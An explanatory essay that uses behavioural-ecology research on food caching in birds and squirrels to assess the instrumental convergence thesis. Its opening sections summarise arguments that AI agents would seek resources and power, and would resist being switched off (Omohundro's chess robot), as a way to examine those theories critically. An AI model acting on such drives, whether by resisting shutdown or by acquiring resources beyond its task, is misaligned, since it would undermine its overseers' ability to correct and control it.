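# What animal caching and foraging research suggests about resource acquisition in AI agents

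## What does it mean to acquire resources as a means to an end?

Instrumental resource acquisition is the gathering or keeping of resources because they help with some further goal, not for their own sake. A person saving for a house does it, and so, in a looser sense, does a squirrel that piles up pine cones in September. The idea is important in research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). Several writers have argued that AI agents, systems that pursue goals through actions over many steps, will tend to gather resources and power almost whatever their goals are. Behavioural ecologists, who study how behaviour affects survival and reproduction in the wild, have long studied a related question: when does an animal benefit from acquiring more than it needs today? The answer depends on circumstances that they have worked out in some detail.

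### The claim about AI agents

The best-known early form of the argument is in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. He listed several "drives" that he expected in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design, including protecting themselves, protecting their goals from modification, and acquiring resources. By a drive he meant a tendency "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

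Omohundro's usual example is a robot that plays chess. If someone switches the robot off, it can't play any more chess, so being switched off is a very bad outcome by the standard of its own goal, and the robot will act to prevent it. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) extended this reasoning to space, time, matter and free energy (energy available to do work). Having more of these helps with almost any goal, and the goal of playing chess gives the robot no reason to care who gets hurt while it gets them.

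Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reduced each drive to a conditional. If a system's goal is to play good chess, and more resources would help it play better, then it should try to get more resources. He added that the same logic covers anything that is trying to accomplish something, including companies, insect hives and bacteria, so we can compare the claim with what animals do. The claim is open to challenge at its second condition, that more resources would help. Whether they would, after accounting for what it takes to get and keep them, is a factual question whose answer could vary from case to case.

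The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the current name, instrumental convergence, for the thesis that agents with very different final goals (goals they have for their own sake) will tend to seek the same means, such as resources and survival. Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that some means would raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. For example, an AI whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi would value land and electricity only because computers take up room and use power.

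Bostrom qualified this claim more than people usually remember. An agent that lacks efficient technology for gathering resources, or for turning them into something useful, may use more resources than it gains by acquiring more. The same can happen when an agent has rivals of similar strength, since they may have taken everything before it arrives. His most alarming conclusion, unlimited acquisition, concerns a superintelligence that has no serious rivals and needs less and less effort to get more. Even a modest goal gives little protection in that case. An agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips could keep gathering resources to count the paperclips again and again, provided the extra checking sacrificed nothing it cared about.

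Later writers have mostly grouped these means under power, an agent's ability to achieve a wide range of possible goals from its current position. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, notes that survival, resources, information and greater intelligence all add to power in this sense. Some researchers have tried to prove, in formal models, that most goals favour gaining power. Tarsney finds some truth in this claim but doubts that it is very useful for prediction, because without knowing an agent's final goals, it is often impossible to tell which option gives it more power. He thinks the claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

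David Thorstad, also a philosopher, doubts that Bostrom's second step follows from his first. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that something can be useful for an agent's goal without the agent pursuing it, because agents have other goals too. He writes that money would help him with many of his aims, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it. Arguments about catastrophe also require a further claim, that agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Research on animals bears on whether resources are useful to an agent, whether the agent would pursue them and how far it would go, though most directly on the first.

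### Storing, defending and fattening

Animals hold resources in several ways, and three of them have attracted a great deal of study.

Caching, or hoarding, is storing food outside the body for later use. Some of the most industrious hoarders belong to the tit and chickadee family, woodland birds that weigh 8 to 20 grams. *Food hoarders and non-hoarders in Paridae* (Brodin, 2025) reports that a willow tit may store 50,000 or more food items in a year, each in its own hiding place. The great tit and the blue tit, which belong to the same family and face similar northern winters, store no food.

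The same birds also differ in whether they defend a territory in winter. Willow tits live in small flocks, usually of four, and each flock keeps other willow tits out of a large area that contains its stores. Great and blue tits wander over still larger ranges in loose flocks whose members come and go, and according to Brodin they generally tolerate others of their own species.

Animals that store food often defend it too. Minor and Koprowski (2015), in *Seed Removal Increased by Scramble Competition with an Invasive Species*, studied two squirrels in the mountains of south-eastern Arizona. The native red squirrel keeps its cones in a central heap and defends about 0.3 hectares around it. Abert's squirrel eats many of the same cones, caches none of them, and ranges over an area about 35 times as large. Wildlife officials brought Abert's squirrels to those mountains only in 1941, after their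 habits had taken shape in other forests, so the contrast does not show two solutions to the same problem.

An animal can also carry its reserves as fat. The Svalbard rock ptarmigan, a grouse of the high Arctic, weighs around 500 grams in summer and may double that by mid-November. *Seasonal differences in jump performance in the Svalbard rock ptarmigan* (Lees, Folkow and colleagues, 2014) puts fat at about 32% of its winter body mass. Other ptarmigan do not fatten significantly, although their food supply is about as unpredictable. Lees and colleagues suspect this is because they face more predators. A fat bird is slow to leave the ground, and on Svalbard the only animal likely to catch one is the Arctic fox.

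### Selection and training

An animal's fitness is how many offspring, and so how many copies of its genes, it can be expected to contribute to later generations. When animals differ in heritable ways that affect fitness, natural selection makes the fitter variants more common. An animal does not have to care about its fitness for this to happen. Willow tits hide seeds today because, in the past, birds that hid seeds left more descendants than birds that did not.

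The best behaviour for an animal often depends on what the others are doing. Biologists therefore look for an evolutionarily stable strategy, a behaviour that, once common, no rare alternative can outcompete. Let W(A, B) be the fitness gained by an animal that plays strategy A against one that plays B. Strategy A is evolutionarily stable if, for every alternative B, either W(A, A) > W(B, A), or the two are equal and W(A, B) > W(B, B). Suppose every bird in a wood hid food and none stole. A rare thief would eat as well as its neighbours without the work of hiding food, so hoarding without theft is not evolutionarily stable. Stability also doesn't guarantee a good outcome for the group, since all the birds might be better off under a rule that a thief could exploit.

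Machine learning has corresponding terms. A policy is the rule that maps a system's situation to an action, or to probabilities over actions. Reward is a number that scores how well the system did on a measure its developers chose. Training repeats three steps. The system acts, a program computes the reward, and an algorithm changes the policy's internal settings to make whatever led to high reward more likely. Today's language models learn to predict text before they are trained on reward. A policy can score well on reward without containing any representation of reward, much as a willow tit can be fit without knowing what fitness is. Researchers disagree about how closely training resembles natural selection.

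### Built-in drives and planned subgoals

An agent can come to gather resources in two different ways. Selection or training may give it a built-in drive to gather them, which works without the agent foreseeing the benefit. Or the agent may work out from its goal and its knowledge of the world that resources would help, and make gathering them a planned subgoal.

Omohundro's word "drive" blurs the difference between an urge and a planned subgoal, and Bostrom objected to it for a related reason. Filing a tax return serves almost any goal a person might have, but nobody feels a drive to do it. Most people file because they see what will happen if they don't. Bostrom's argument is about planned subgoals like this, which is why he expects convergence to become more reliable as agents become more intelligent and better at recognising what would help them.

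An animal or AI agent that plans to acquire resources can look identical to one that acquires them because of a drive, but their behavior should differ when conditions change. If a stored resource loses its value, a planner that knows this should stop storing it, while one acting on a drive may keep going. If a resource appears that is new to both the animal's ancestors and the agent's training, a planner can pursue it immediately, while one acting on a drive will respond only if it resembles a familiar resource.

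O'Hagan, Donley and colleagues (2025), in *Responses of coal tits (Periparus ater) to aversive food*, ran a test of the first kind by accident while trying to train birds for another purpose. They offered seven coal tits, a hoarding species, pieces of peanut soaked in either water or bitter quinine. The birds disliked the quinine, finishing 71% of the plain pieces they picked up but only 22% of the bitter ones. Yet they hoarded 45% of the bitter pieces and 16% of the plain ones. Among the pieces they left uneaten, they were as likely to hoard one kind as the other. In a second experiment, with six birds and larger pieces, no bird finished a bitter piece while both kinds were on offer, but the birds still hoarded 55% of the bitter pieces they picked up. O'Hagan and colleagues conclude that the decision to hoard is compulsive and automatic.

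That is probably right, although a bird that did plan ahead might also store some bitter nuts, since, as the researchers point out, a bitter nut may be better than none on a bad day. But there were still plenty of good nuts on the table, which counts against this reading. In a third experiment, the researchers dyed the nuts so that colour showed the taste, and the three birds that learned the colours never picked up a bitter piece. So what the birds had learned about value did guide which nuts they collected, but once a nut was in the beak, the urge to hide it seems to have taken over.

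Flexibility by itself doesn't show planning either. O'Hagan and colleagues cite earlier work in which black-capped chickadees hoarded more as the days grew shorter, and a moderate rise in corticosterone, a stress hormone, made mountain chickadees hoard more. The response to day length looks like preparation for winter, but the corticosterone result shows that a change in body chemistry can increase hoarding even when the winter ahead is no different. Selection can produce a drive that follows a cue, and the drive will look intelligent as long as the cue remains reliable.

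Better evidence of planning would be an animal storing food to meet a need that it has recently learned about but does not feel at the time. *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future* describes an experiment in which Raby and colleagues looked for this. California scrub-jays spent each of six days in one of two compartments, only one of which had food early in the morning. On the sixth evening the birds could store food in both for the first time, and they put more in the compartment that had lacked food in the morning. Whether jays plan is still disputed. Even if they do, the urge to cache may be built in, and the birds may plan only where to store the food.

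Training can produce the same sort of mismatch as the bitter peanuts. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys in a simple game. It also learned to collect keys, and in versions of the game with plenty of them, it gathered keys and ignored the chests. A planner whose goal was to open chests would have had no use for surplus keys. Thorstad doubts that systems trained on very broad data would make such a crude mistake, and notes that any current language model can explain why hoarding the keys would be wrong. That explanation is evidence of the model's knowledge, but experimenters have to measure its behavior over a long task separately.

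The two routes also differ in timing. Omohundro said in his talk that evolution and economic competition put pressure only on weaknesses that some competitor is already exploiting, whereas a system that examines its own design could prepare for threats nobody has yet posed. If so, a long record of animals that don't stockpile is good evidence about which drives selection produces, but much weaker evidence about what a capable planner would do in an unprecedented situation.

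### Why animals are informative

Selection has shaped every living animal by the same measure, fitness, yet animals differ widely in how much they acquire. A single standard of success is therefore not enough to produce heavy acquisition. Even within the crow family, a Clark's nutcracker stores between 20,000 and more than 100,000 seeds each autumn and depends heavily on them to survive the winter, while the western jackdaw seldom stores anything. Daw, Beheim and Wascher (2025), in *Evolutionary drivers of caching behaviour in corvids*, searched for records on 128 species of the family and could classify 58. They counted 21 specialists, which store long-lasting food in season for much later use, 34 generalists, which store many kinds of food for short periods, and 3 species that rarely or never cache.

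Those numbers give some support to instrumental convergence, since 55 of the 58 species store food at least sometimes. They may overstate how common storing is, because Daw and colleagues found no records for 65 other species, and observers are more likely to record a bird storing food than one not storing it. All animals take in energy, so the thesis in its weakest form, that agents will seek some resources, is true of all animals and not very interesting. Animals differ in how much they acquire beyond their immediate needs, how long they keep it, and whether they shut others out.

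Bostrom's thesis covers a wide range of goals and a wide range of situations. Natural selection holds the measure of success fixed across species, so comparing them provides little evidence about agents with exotic aims, such as counting grains of sand. Species do differ in their situations, bodies and abilities, including climate, diet, rivals, thieves, predators and memory.

The way animals cache food has also changed many times during evolution. Daw and colleagues infer that both specialist and generalist caching evolved more than once within the crow family. According to the University of Arizona's *Squirreling it away*, a study of nearly all caching mammal species found repeated switches between larder-hoarding (keeping food in one or a few places that the owner can guard) and scatter-hoarding (hiding it in many small, unguarded places). This repetition lets biologists check whether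 a habit follows from an animal's circumstances or merely from its ancestry. If unrelated species take up the same habit whenever they meet the same conditions, the conditions probably cause it.

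## When does storing food pay, and which species do it?

Omohundro's argument holds only if more resources help, after counting what it takes to get and keep them. Biologists have written out this condition for stored food and measured parts of it. An animal with a nut can eat it now or store it, but storing it is risky because by January the animal may have died, the nut may have rotted, or the animal may have forgotten where it is.

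### The storing inequality

Storing an item pays when

later value × s × q × r > value now + c

Here s is the chance that the owner is still alive when it needs the food, q is the chance that the food keeps until then, and r is the chance that the owner finds it, which depends on the owner's memory and on whether thieves take the food first. The term c accounts for the time, energy and danger of hiding the food. Value means contribution to fitness, so a seed is worth far more to a starving bird that needs it to survive the night than to a bird that is already full.

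Suppose s, q and r are each 0.8. Their product is 0.512, so even if hiding the item takes no time or energy, it has to be worth almost twice as much later as it is now. If the animal finds only 40% of its caches, the item has to be worth almost four times as much. An animal whose food is equally valuable all year should therefore never store any, however good its hiding places are.

If a seed is worth 0.1 units to a well-fed bird in October and 1 unit in January, and c is 0.05, the left side is 0.512 and the right side is 0.15, so the bird should store the seed. In a milder place, where the seed would be worth only 0.2 units in January, the left side falls to about 0.1, so a bird with the same goal and abilities should eat it.

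Animals don't need to do this calculation themselves. *Fox Squirrels Match Food Assessment and Cache Effort to Value and Scarcity* notes that many caching movements are innate, but the animal still has to divide its effort among particular items, and selection can favour good ways of doing so. According to *Does caching strategy vary with microclimate in endangered Mt. Graham red squirrels?*, squirrels generally prefer to cache items that are large or slow to spoil. Both preferences fit the inequality, because a large nut provides more later value per trip and a durable one has a higher q.

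In *Food storage in a changing world*, Sutton, Strickland and Norris (2016) put numbers into a short formula from the biologists Andersson and Krebs, F = Gp − C. G is the nutrition an animal gets from eating the item later, p is the chance that it retrieves the item, and C is what the animal loses by not eating it straight away. Storing benefits the animal when F is positive. Their example is the Canada jay, a member of the crow family that survives the northern winter on food it hid in late summer and autumn.

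Researchers had left mealworms in simulated caches at two sites in Ontario over the period when jays would store and retrieve them. By March, the mealworms held an average of 0.977 kilocalories at the colder northern site and 0.663 at the southern site. For p, the chance that a jay recovers a stored item, Sutton, Strickland and Norris used 0.84, a figure from nutcrackers. For C, they used about 0.33 kilocalories, the energy a jay uses in ten minutes, which was their guess at how long it needs to find another item as good. The gain from storing one mealworm is therefore 0.50 kilocalories in the north and 0.23 in the south. On these figures, a northern jay gains energy by storing if it recovers more than about a third of its mealworms, while a southern jay has to recover more than about half.

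C is low here because the jay stores food when food is plentiful, so it can soon replace what it puts away. Storing would lose energy if finding another mealworm took more than about 25 minutes in the north, or 17 in the south. Sutton, Strickland and Norris acknowledge that these estimates are crude. The estimates also understate the benefit of storing by valuing a calorie in March the same as one in September, and overstate it by leaving out the chance that the jay dies before eating the food.

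### How much should a lone forager store?

The inequality covers a single item. The best size for a whole hoard depends on how the benefits and drawbacks of storing food change as the hoard grows. Brodin, Lundborg and Clark (2001), in *The effect of dominance on food hoarding*, modeled this for birds such as the willow tit. Their model mainly concerns flocks where high-ranking birds rob low-ranking ones, but the simplest case, a bird with an area to itself, has an exact solution.

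Let h be the number of items the bird stores and h0 the background supply, the food it can find in winter without having stored anything. Over the winter it finds some fixed share, a, of all this food, so it eats a(h0 + h) items. Storing also uses energy and exposes the bird to predators. The model treats every stored item as reducing the chance of survival by the same small proportion, k, so the chance of surviving the costs of storing h items is e^(−kh). If fitness is proportional to the food eaten, then

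F(h) = a(h0 + h)e^(−kh)

Differentiating with respect to h gives

dF/dh = a e^(−kh) [1 − k(h0 + h)]

The slope is positive as long as h0 + h is below 1/k, and negative above it. Fitness therefore peaks when h0 + h equals 1/k, and the best hoard is

h* = 1/k − h0

If h0 is 1/k or more, the slope is never positive, so the best hoard is zero. Otherwise, the bird should aim for a total of 1/k items and store whatever the background supply doesn't cover, so each extra item of background supply replaces one stored item.

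For their standard case, Brodin and colleagues set h0 at 10,000 and k at 0.000025, which means each stored item adds about a 1 in 40,000 chance of dying. The table shows this case and several others.

| Cost per item (k) | Background supply (h0) | Target total (1/k) | Best hoard (h*) | Chance of surviving the costs of storing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000025 | 0 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 37% |
| 0.000025 | 10,000 | 40,000 | 30,000 | 47% |
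| 0.000025 | 30,000 | 40,000 | 10,000 | 78% |
| 0.000025 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.00005 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 61% |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 | 100% |

Every bird in the table would always benefit from more food, but two of them should store none. One can find enough food in winter, and the other would lose more by storing each item than it would gain. So having a goal that more resources would always serve is not enough to make an agent stockpile them, even if it has no other goals.

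Brodin and colleagues chose k so that the model would produce roughly 30,000 items, because field estimates for several kinds of tit run from 40,000 to 80,000, so the figure is not a successful prediction. They point out that a survival rate of 47% is normal only in severe winters, and that storing is probably not the only thing killing birds. The model is useful for showing how the hoard changes when the costs or the background supply change.

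Even that gives unrealistic results when storing an item carries very little risk. If k were a hundred times smaller, the best hoard would be nearly four million items, and the bird would still run a 63% risk of dying from the effort of storing them. This result comes from assuming that fitness keeps rising in proportion to food, which makes it worth taking ever more risk to store more. Brodin and colleagues say that a bird facing so little risk per item would run out of time first, and that a fitness curve that levels off would be more realistic at the extremes.

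Suppose instead that the goal is satiable, so that food beyond a total of 25,000 items adds nothing. With the same very small k and a background supply of 10,000, the bird should store 15,000 items, at a risk of less than half of one per cent. As k falls, a bird with a satiable goal eventually stops storing more and only faces less risk, whereas a bird with an insatiable goal keeps storing more. Bostrom's superintelligence, which needs less and less effort to acquire more, is like a bird with a tiny k, so how much it acquires depends heavily on whether its goal is satiable.

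A real bird also has to store before it knows how much food the winter will supply. Say that the background supply is zero in half of all winters and 20,000 in the other half. The average is still 10,000, but a bad winter affects every bird in the wood at once, and a lineage that does badly in one winter has fewer descendants to benefit from the next. Over many generations, selection therefore favours the strategy with the highest fitness multiplied across winters, which is not always the one with the highest average. With k at its standard value, unpredictability raises the best hoard in this example by only 8%, from 30,000 to about 32,400.

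Some animals store food for only a few hours or days. *Why hoard?* (McNamara, Houston and Krebs, 1990) models a small bird in winter that can keep a surplus either as fat or in caches. Hoarding has the advantage when carrying fat is a handicap, because the bird can hide food early in the day, stay light, and eat the food before dusk to last the night. *Food storing in the Paridae* (Sherry, 1989) reports field experiments in which tits collected some of their food a few days after hiding it. Over so short a time, the animal will probably survive and its food will probably keep, so storing is worthwhile even if food becomes only modestly more valuable.

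### Food has to keep

Spoilage limits what animals can store, and for how long. Sutton, Strickland and Norris classified 203 vertebrate species that store food. About 38% store it long-term, defined as more than ten days and usually from one season to another. Of these, 91% rely on food that keeps well, mainly seeds and nuts. Just four of the 203 species store only highly perishable food and keep it long-term: the Canada jay, the Siberian jay, the bull-headed shrike and the wolverine. Predators mostly store meat briefly. A leopard, for example, drags a carcass into a tree to keep it from lions and hyenas.

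The cones that red squirrels pile up in the Yukon are at the other extreme. Northern Woodlands' *Seed money* describes heaps of as many as 20,000, which stay edible for several years. One heap had 13 owners over more than 30 years. The survival term still belongs in the inequality, because if another squirrel eats the cones after the owner dies, this raises the owner's fitness only if the two are related.

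Cold weather helps food keep. Bacteria and fungi on frozen food generally stop growing at about −8°C, though some continue down to around −12°C. Damp air speeds up decay, and Sutton, Strickland and Norris think that storing perishable food is probably not worthwhile for much of the year at low latitudes. A hard winter can therefore favour storing both by making food scarce and by preserving what the animal has hidden, so it is difficult to tell from a map of where storing species live which effect matters more.

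The four long-term storers of perishable food all live through cold winters, and a winter that keeps thawing can be worse for them than one that stays cold. Ice crystals break open the cells in meat and berries, and when the food thaws, nutrients leak out and microbes feed on them. Sutton, Strickland and colleagues (2019), in *Autumn freeze-thaw events carry over to depress late-winter reproductive performance*, looked for the effects of thawing in 40 years of records covering 718 Canada jay nests in Algonquin Park, Ontario. The jays breed in late winter, when fresh food is still scarce. The number of freeze-thaw events each autumn ranged from 20 to 57.

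After autumns with more freeze-thaw events, the jays had smaller broods, their nestlings were in poorer condition, and more nests failed. The effect on nest failure was stronger for pairs that bred later, as one would expect if food stored for longer had deteriorated more. This is good indirect evidence for spoilage, but nobody examined the jays' caches, and autumns with many thaws may differ in other ways. The number of freeze-thaw events showed no upward trend over the 40 years, so it can't easily explain the population's decline on its own. In a later paper, *Climate-driven carry-over effects negatively influence population growth rate*, Sutton, Strickland and colleagues used 38 years of data to trace such effects through to the growth of the whole population.

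Some birds can slow spoilage. Daw and colleagues mention spotted nutcrackers, which prefer to hide seeds in places that slow their deterioration. Even seeds can be lost, because they become inedible once they germinate.

### Do animals that store more do better?

If storing food is an adaptation, animals that store and recover more of it should live longer or leave more offspring. *Fitness consequences of hoarding behaviour in the Eurasian red squirrel* (Wauters, Suhonen and Dhondt, 1995) provides the clearest early evidence over whole lifetimes. Squirrels that recovered many of the tree seeds in their caches gained weight and were more likely to survive the spring breeding season. Those that spent more time recovering food also lived longer, and the females tended to wean more young over their lives. Food recovery had no significant effect on whether a female had a spring litter.

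These are correlations, and a healthy squirrel with a good patch of forest might both recover more food and live longer. In *A prudent hoarder*, Nilsson, Källander and Persson (1993) more directly measured nutrition, a step between recovering food and living longer. They studied the growth of replacement feathers in European nuthatches, which reflects how well a bird is eating. The nuthatches retrieved food at least 98 days after storing it, and long-term hoarding improved their nutrition. Brodin and colleagues cite estimates that stored food can make up 25–85% of the winter diet for the willow tit and 70–100% for Clark's nutcracker.

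Male and female North American red squirrels need stored food at different times. Males spend the most energy on breeding in winter and early spring, when they have almost nothing to eat except their stored cones. Females spend the most while producing milk, when fresh food may be available. If a stored cone is worth more when other food is scarce, males should gain more from a large hoard than females.

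In *Sex-specific effects of capital resources on reproductive timing and success in red squirrels*, Haines and colleagues (2022) found that Yukon males with more stored cones sired more young. Females with bigger hoards had more surviving offspring only if they bred early, before the fresh food arrived. General good health and strength would not obviously produce this difference between the sexes, so the result is better evidence for the value of the food itself than a simple correlation would be. Males also typically store more than females, by about 1,300 cones according to Northern Woodlands. In an earlier doctoral thesis, Haines (2017) found that males with more stored cones also lived longer and had greater lifetime reproductive success.

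In *Linking intraspecific variation in territory size, cone supply, and survival*, LaMontagne, Williams and colleagues (2013) mapped cones over 62.5 hectares of Yukon spruce forest during four years with poor crops. The size of a squirrel's hoard was a better predictor of winter survival than the size of its territory, and the number of cones growing on the territory did not predict survival.

But one of the researchers, Stan Boutin, told the Yukon News that the correlation between stored cones and survival "wasn't very good" (*Kluane squirrel observatory yields ever more surprises*). He said the only big differences they found were between adults and squirrels in their first year, which had smaller territories and fewer cones. Young squirrels also die more often, for several reasons, so some of the link between hoards and survival may be an effect of age.

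### Why do some species store nothing?

*The Individual Division of Food Hoarding in Autumn Brandt's Voles* lists the ways an animal can survive the lean season without storing food: migrating, living off body fat, hibernating, or stealing from animals that do store it. Long-term hoarding is pointless for a migratory bird, which will be hundreds of kilometres away when the food would be useful. Brodin therefore treats staying put for the winter as a requirement for long-term hoarding.

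Daw and colleagues made the largest comparison of food storing within a single bird family, the crow family. They could classify 58 of the 128 species, only 3 of them as non-cachers. Another 5 species store food, but the records were too limited to show how. Daw and colleagues then tested whether climate, diet, range of habitats, location, body size or breeding in groups could predict how a species stores food.

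Only latitude and body mass had a detectable effect. Specialists tend to be smaller than generalists and to live further from the equator. Both results make sense because a seed gains more value between autumn and winter at high latitudes, where seasons are stronger, and small birds are more vulnerable to shortages, since they burn more energy for their weight.

But the evidence for the effects of latitude and body mass is fairly weak. The range of plausible values for each comes very close to zero, and the simulation used to estimate them produced the equivalent of only 51 independent draws for latitude and 27 for body mass, compared with around 500 for most other factors. Observers have also studied southern species much less than northern ones, which may partly explain why Daw and colleagues found no specialists in the Southern Hemisphere.

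The comparison provides almost no evidence about why a species would store no food. Daw and colleagues left the three non-cachers out of the statistical model because there were so few, so the results for latitude and body mass only distinguish one way of storing from another. Any three species are also likely to have several things in common by chance. Another 65 species have no records, so non-cachers could make up anywhere from 2% of the family, if all 65 store food, to 53%, if none do.

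Even a well-known bird can be classified as a food-storing species or not. Sutton, Strickland and Norris list the western jackdaw as a short-term cacher, though according to Daw and colleagues it seldom caches.

The tits are more useful here because the family includes well-studied species that clearly store nothing. Štorchová, Landová and Frynta (2010), in *Why some tits store food and others do not*, compared the ecology of storing and non-storing species across the family. Living in North America and belonging to the genus *Poecile*, which includes the willow tit and the chickadees, predicted storing better than any of the ecological traits did. A particular tit may store food partly because its ancestors did.

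Still, the ecological differences offer some support for the lone-forager model. The storing *Poecile* species live in mixed or coniferous woods, where food is abundant in one season and scarce in another. Non-storing tits tend to prefer woodland edges and open country, where they can find something else to eat, which in the model is a larger background supply.

An animal's background supply depends on its abilities as well as on where it lives. Brodin describes great and blue tits as generalists that will eat almost anything edible, whereas the hoarding tits usually concentrate on a few kinds of seed and insect. Great tits have learned to drum on beehives in winter until the bees walk out, and some kill hibernating bats. Over the last century they have also spread into the northern forests of Scandinavia and Finland. When it gets very cold there, they leave the forest for the nearest houses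 with bird feeders.

A great tit in the far north faces much the same winter as a willow tit, but it can get food that the willow tit rarely uses. This fits the idea that a good background supply removes the need to store. The reverse could also be true, since a bird without stores has more reason to become good at finding new foods. Evidence from tits alone can't show whether this skill or the lack of storing came first.

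Comparisons within a species help because they largely avoid the problem of ancestry. Acorn woodpeckers drill holes in trees and store acorns in them, but Daw and colleagues cite reports that populations in Central and South America store considerably less than those further north. The model predicts this difference if the southern birds can find more to eat all year, although the reports compare only a few places, which differ in other ways besides their winters.

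How much food an animal stores can depend on population density rather than climate. In *Evolutionary lability of food caching behaviour in mammals*, Mahoney and Pasch (2024) found that mammals were more likely to be larder-hoarders if they lived in colder climates or at high population densities. But in long-term records of one red squirrel species, *Tamiasciurus fremonti*, hoarding intensity rose with the number of squirrels and showed no relationship with climate. More neighbours reduce the background supply of food for each squirrel, as a bad winter would, and also bring more potential thieves. Mahoney and Pasch couldn't tell which of the two was responsible.

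## What does theft do to hoarding?

In the storing inequality, theft lowers the chance that the owner finds its food. Theft also feeds competitors that did none of the storing, which the inequality leaves out. If thieves profit from a store as much as its owner does, they should leave more descendants than the owner, and hoarding should die out, yet it is common. Zwolak, Clement and colleagues (2021), in *Mast seeding promotes evolution of scatter-hoarding*, cite a count of 1,279 plant species that rely on scatter-hoarding animals to spread their seeds, and they think the true number is higher.

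### The recovery advantage

*The history of scatter hoarding studies* (2010) dates the modern study of this puzzle to 1978, when Andersson and Krebs published a model of hoarders and thieves. In their model, the net benefit of storing an item is F = Gp − C, where G is the item's later value, p is the owner's chance of retrieving it, and C is the loss from not eating it now. They argued that when other animals share the area, a positive F isn't enough, and the hoarder must also be more likely than the others to find what it stored.

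A simple flock shows why. Suppose k birds in the flock store H items each and the rest store nothing. Let t be the chance that any particular flock-mate finds a given item. The two kinds of bird then gain

hoarder: HGp + (k − 1)HGt − HC

non-hoarder: kHGt

The hoarder eats from its own stores and from those of the other k − 1 hoarders, and pays for storing. The non-hoarder eats from all k hoards and pays nothing. Subtracting one line from the other and dividing by H shows that the hoarder does better only if G(p − t) > C, or

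p − t > C/G

If a hoarder is no more likely than its flock-mates to find the food it stored, the left side is zero, and the hoarder does worse than they do however valuable the food is.

Suppose a flock of four eventually eats 80% of what any member stores, with G at 1 and C at 0.15. If the owner is no better than the others at finding its stored items, each bird eats 20% of them. The hoarder then gains 0.20 − 0.15 = 0.05 per item, while each flock-mate gains 0.20 without having stored it. If the owner finds 35% and each of the others finds 15%, the hoarder gains 0.35 − 0.15 = 0.20 per item, which is more than the 0.15 each flock-mate gains.

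Owners have an advantage over thieves in recovering caches, though its size varies. Zwolak and colleagues report that in most rodent studies, owners are only two to four times as likely to recover a cache as an animal that doesn't know where it is. Brodin and colleagues cite work on willow tits and Siberian jays in which researchers traced radioactively labelled food into the birds' feathers. Owners found five to seven times as much of their own stores as thieves did.

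These figures are ratios, but the condition depends on a difference. An owner with a threefold advantage might find 30% of its caches when each thief finds 10%, a gap of 20 percentage points. If many thieves and a wet autumn reduce these rates to 3% and 1%, the advantage is still threefold but the gap is only 2 points, so storing is worthwhile only if it takes very little effort.

An owner can gain an advantage over thieves by remembering where its food is, storing it where no other animal feeds, choosing a type of hiding place that others rarely search, or hiding very small amounts. *Competing seed consumers drive the evolution of scatter-hoarding* compares a hoarding mouse, *Acomys subspinosus*, with a rival that eats the same seeds. In the field, up to 76% of the hoarder's caches held a single seed. The hoarder found caches of every size equally well in wet and dry soil, but its rival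 was poor at finding single seeds in dry soil. This advantage depends on the weather, because the rival can find single seeds too when rain wets the soil.

### Flock-mates or the whole population?

Smulders (1998), in *A game theoretical model of the evolution of food hoarding*, came to a different answer. In his model, hoarders with no memory or other special means of finding their stores can invade a population of non-hoarders, as long as winters are very severe.

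The two results seem to differ mainly in who counts as a competitor. *Energy Management and Foraging Behaviour in Food Hoarding Paridae* (Vinken, 2024) describes the 1978 model as a contest within a group of hoarders and non-hoarders. Smulders modelled a game "against the field", in which a bird feeds in a small flock but its success is measured against the whole population.

In the flock of four with no recovery advantage, a lone hoarder gains 0.05 per item, its three flock-mates gain 0.20 each, and birds in other flocks gain nothing. The hoarder does worse than its flock-mates but better than birds in other flocks. In a forest with hundreds of flocks, nearly all of its competitors belong to other flocks, so the average non-hoarder gains almost nothing from its stores. The condition for a hoarder to do better than the average non-hoarder therefore reduces to Gp > C, the same as for an animal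 alone.

This also explains why Smulders's result depended on severe winters. If a stored item were worth 0.5 instead of 1, the hoarder's 20% share would bring in 0.10, less than the 0.15 it gave up. The return would also be 0.10 if the item were still worth 1 but a flock of eight cut the hoarder's share to 10%. Vinken summarises the result as showing that individual benefit isn't strictly necessary, provided groups with hoarders outperform groups without. In the original example, at least, the hoarder does benefit, but less than the birds around it.

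The right comparison depends on how far animals and their young spread. On an island with a single flock, a bird would compete only with its flock-mates, and the 1978 condition would apply in full. Winter flocks of tits contain unrelated birds from a much larger breeding population, so Smulders's comparison probably fits them better.

Smulders's result is more modest than it first sounds. Brodin and colleagues point out that his model leads to a mixture of hoarders and non-hoarders that steal. Once hoarding is common, cheaters don't benefit in the model because groups are small and flock-mates feed in different places. A bird that feeds in its own part of the trees is more likely than its flock-mates to come across its own stores, which gives it a recovery advantage even if it remembers nothing.

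### Stealing it back

Vander Wall and Jenkins (2003), in *Reciprocal pilferage and the evolution of food-hoarding behavior*, found reported losses to theft of 2 to 30% of caches per day. At a steady 2%, half of a hoard is gone in about five weeks and 87% after 100 days. At 30%, half is gone in two days and 97% in ten. At rates near 30%, an animal that stores seeds in October for January can't expect to eat many of them, even if it remembers where it put them.

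In a few species, such as acorn woodpeckers and beavers, the thieves are relatives, so theft still helps spread the owner's genes. Vander Wall and Jenkins proposed a different explanation for most rodents, chickadees and tits, which live alone or in small groups on overlapping ranges. All thieves of the owner's own species also cache food, as do many thieves of other species, so an animal that loses seeds to its neighbours can take seeds from them later. Vander Wall and Jenkins call this reciprocal pilferage and argue that it can be stable even though each animal acts selfishly.

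Reciprocity makes theft less damaging, but it doesn't explain why an animal should keep storing food. An animal that stopped could still rob its neighbours. For each item it didn't store, it would save C and lose only the Gp it could expect to recover from its own cache. So storing is still worthwhile only if Gp > C, and p becomes tiny if many animals share the caches equally. Vander Wall and Jenkins accept that owners often have some advantage in recovering their own caches. Reciprocal pilferage probably needs either that advantage or a small group of neighbours.

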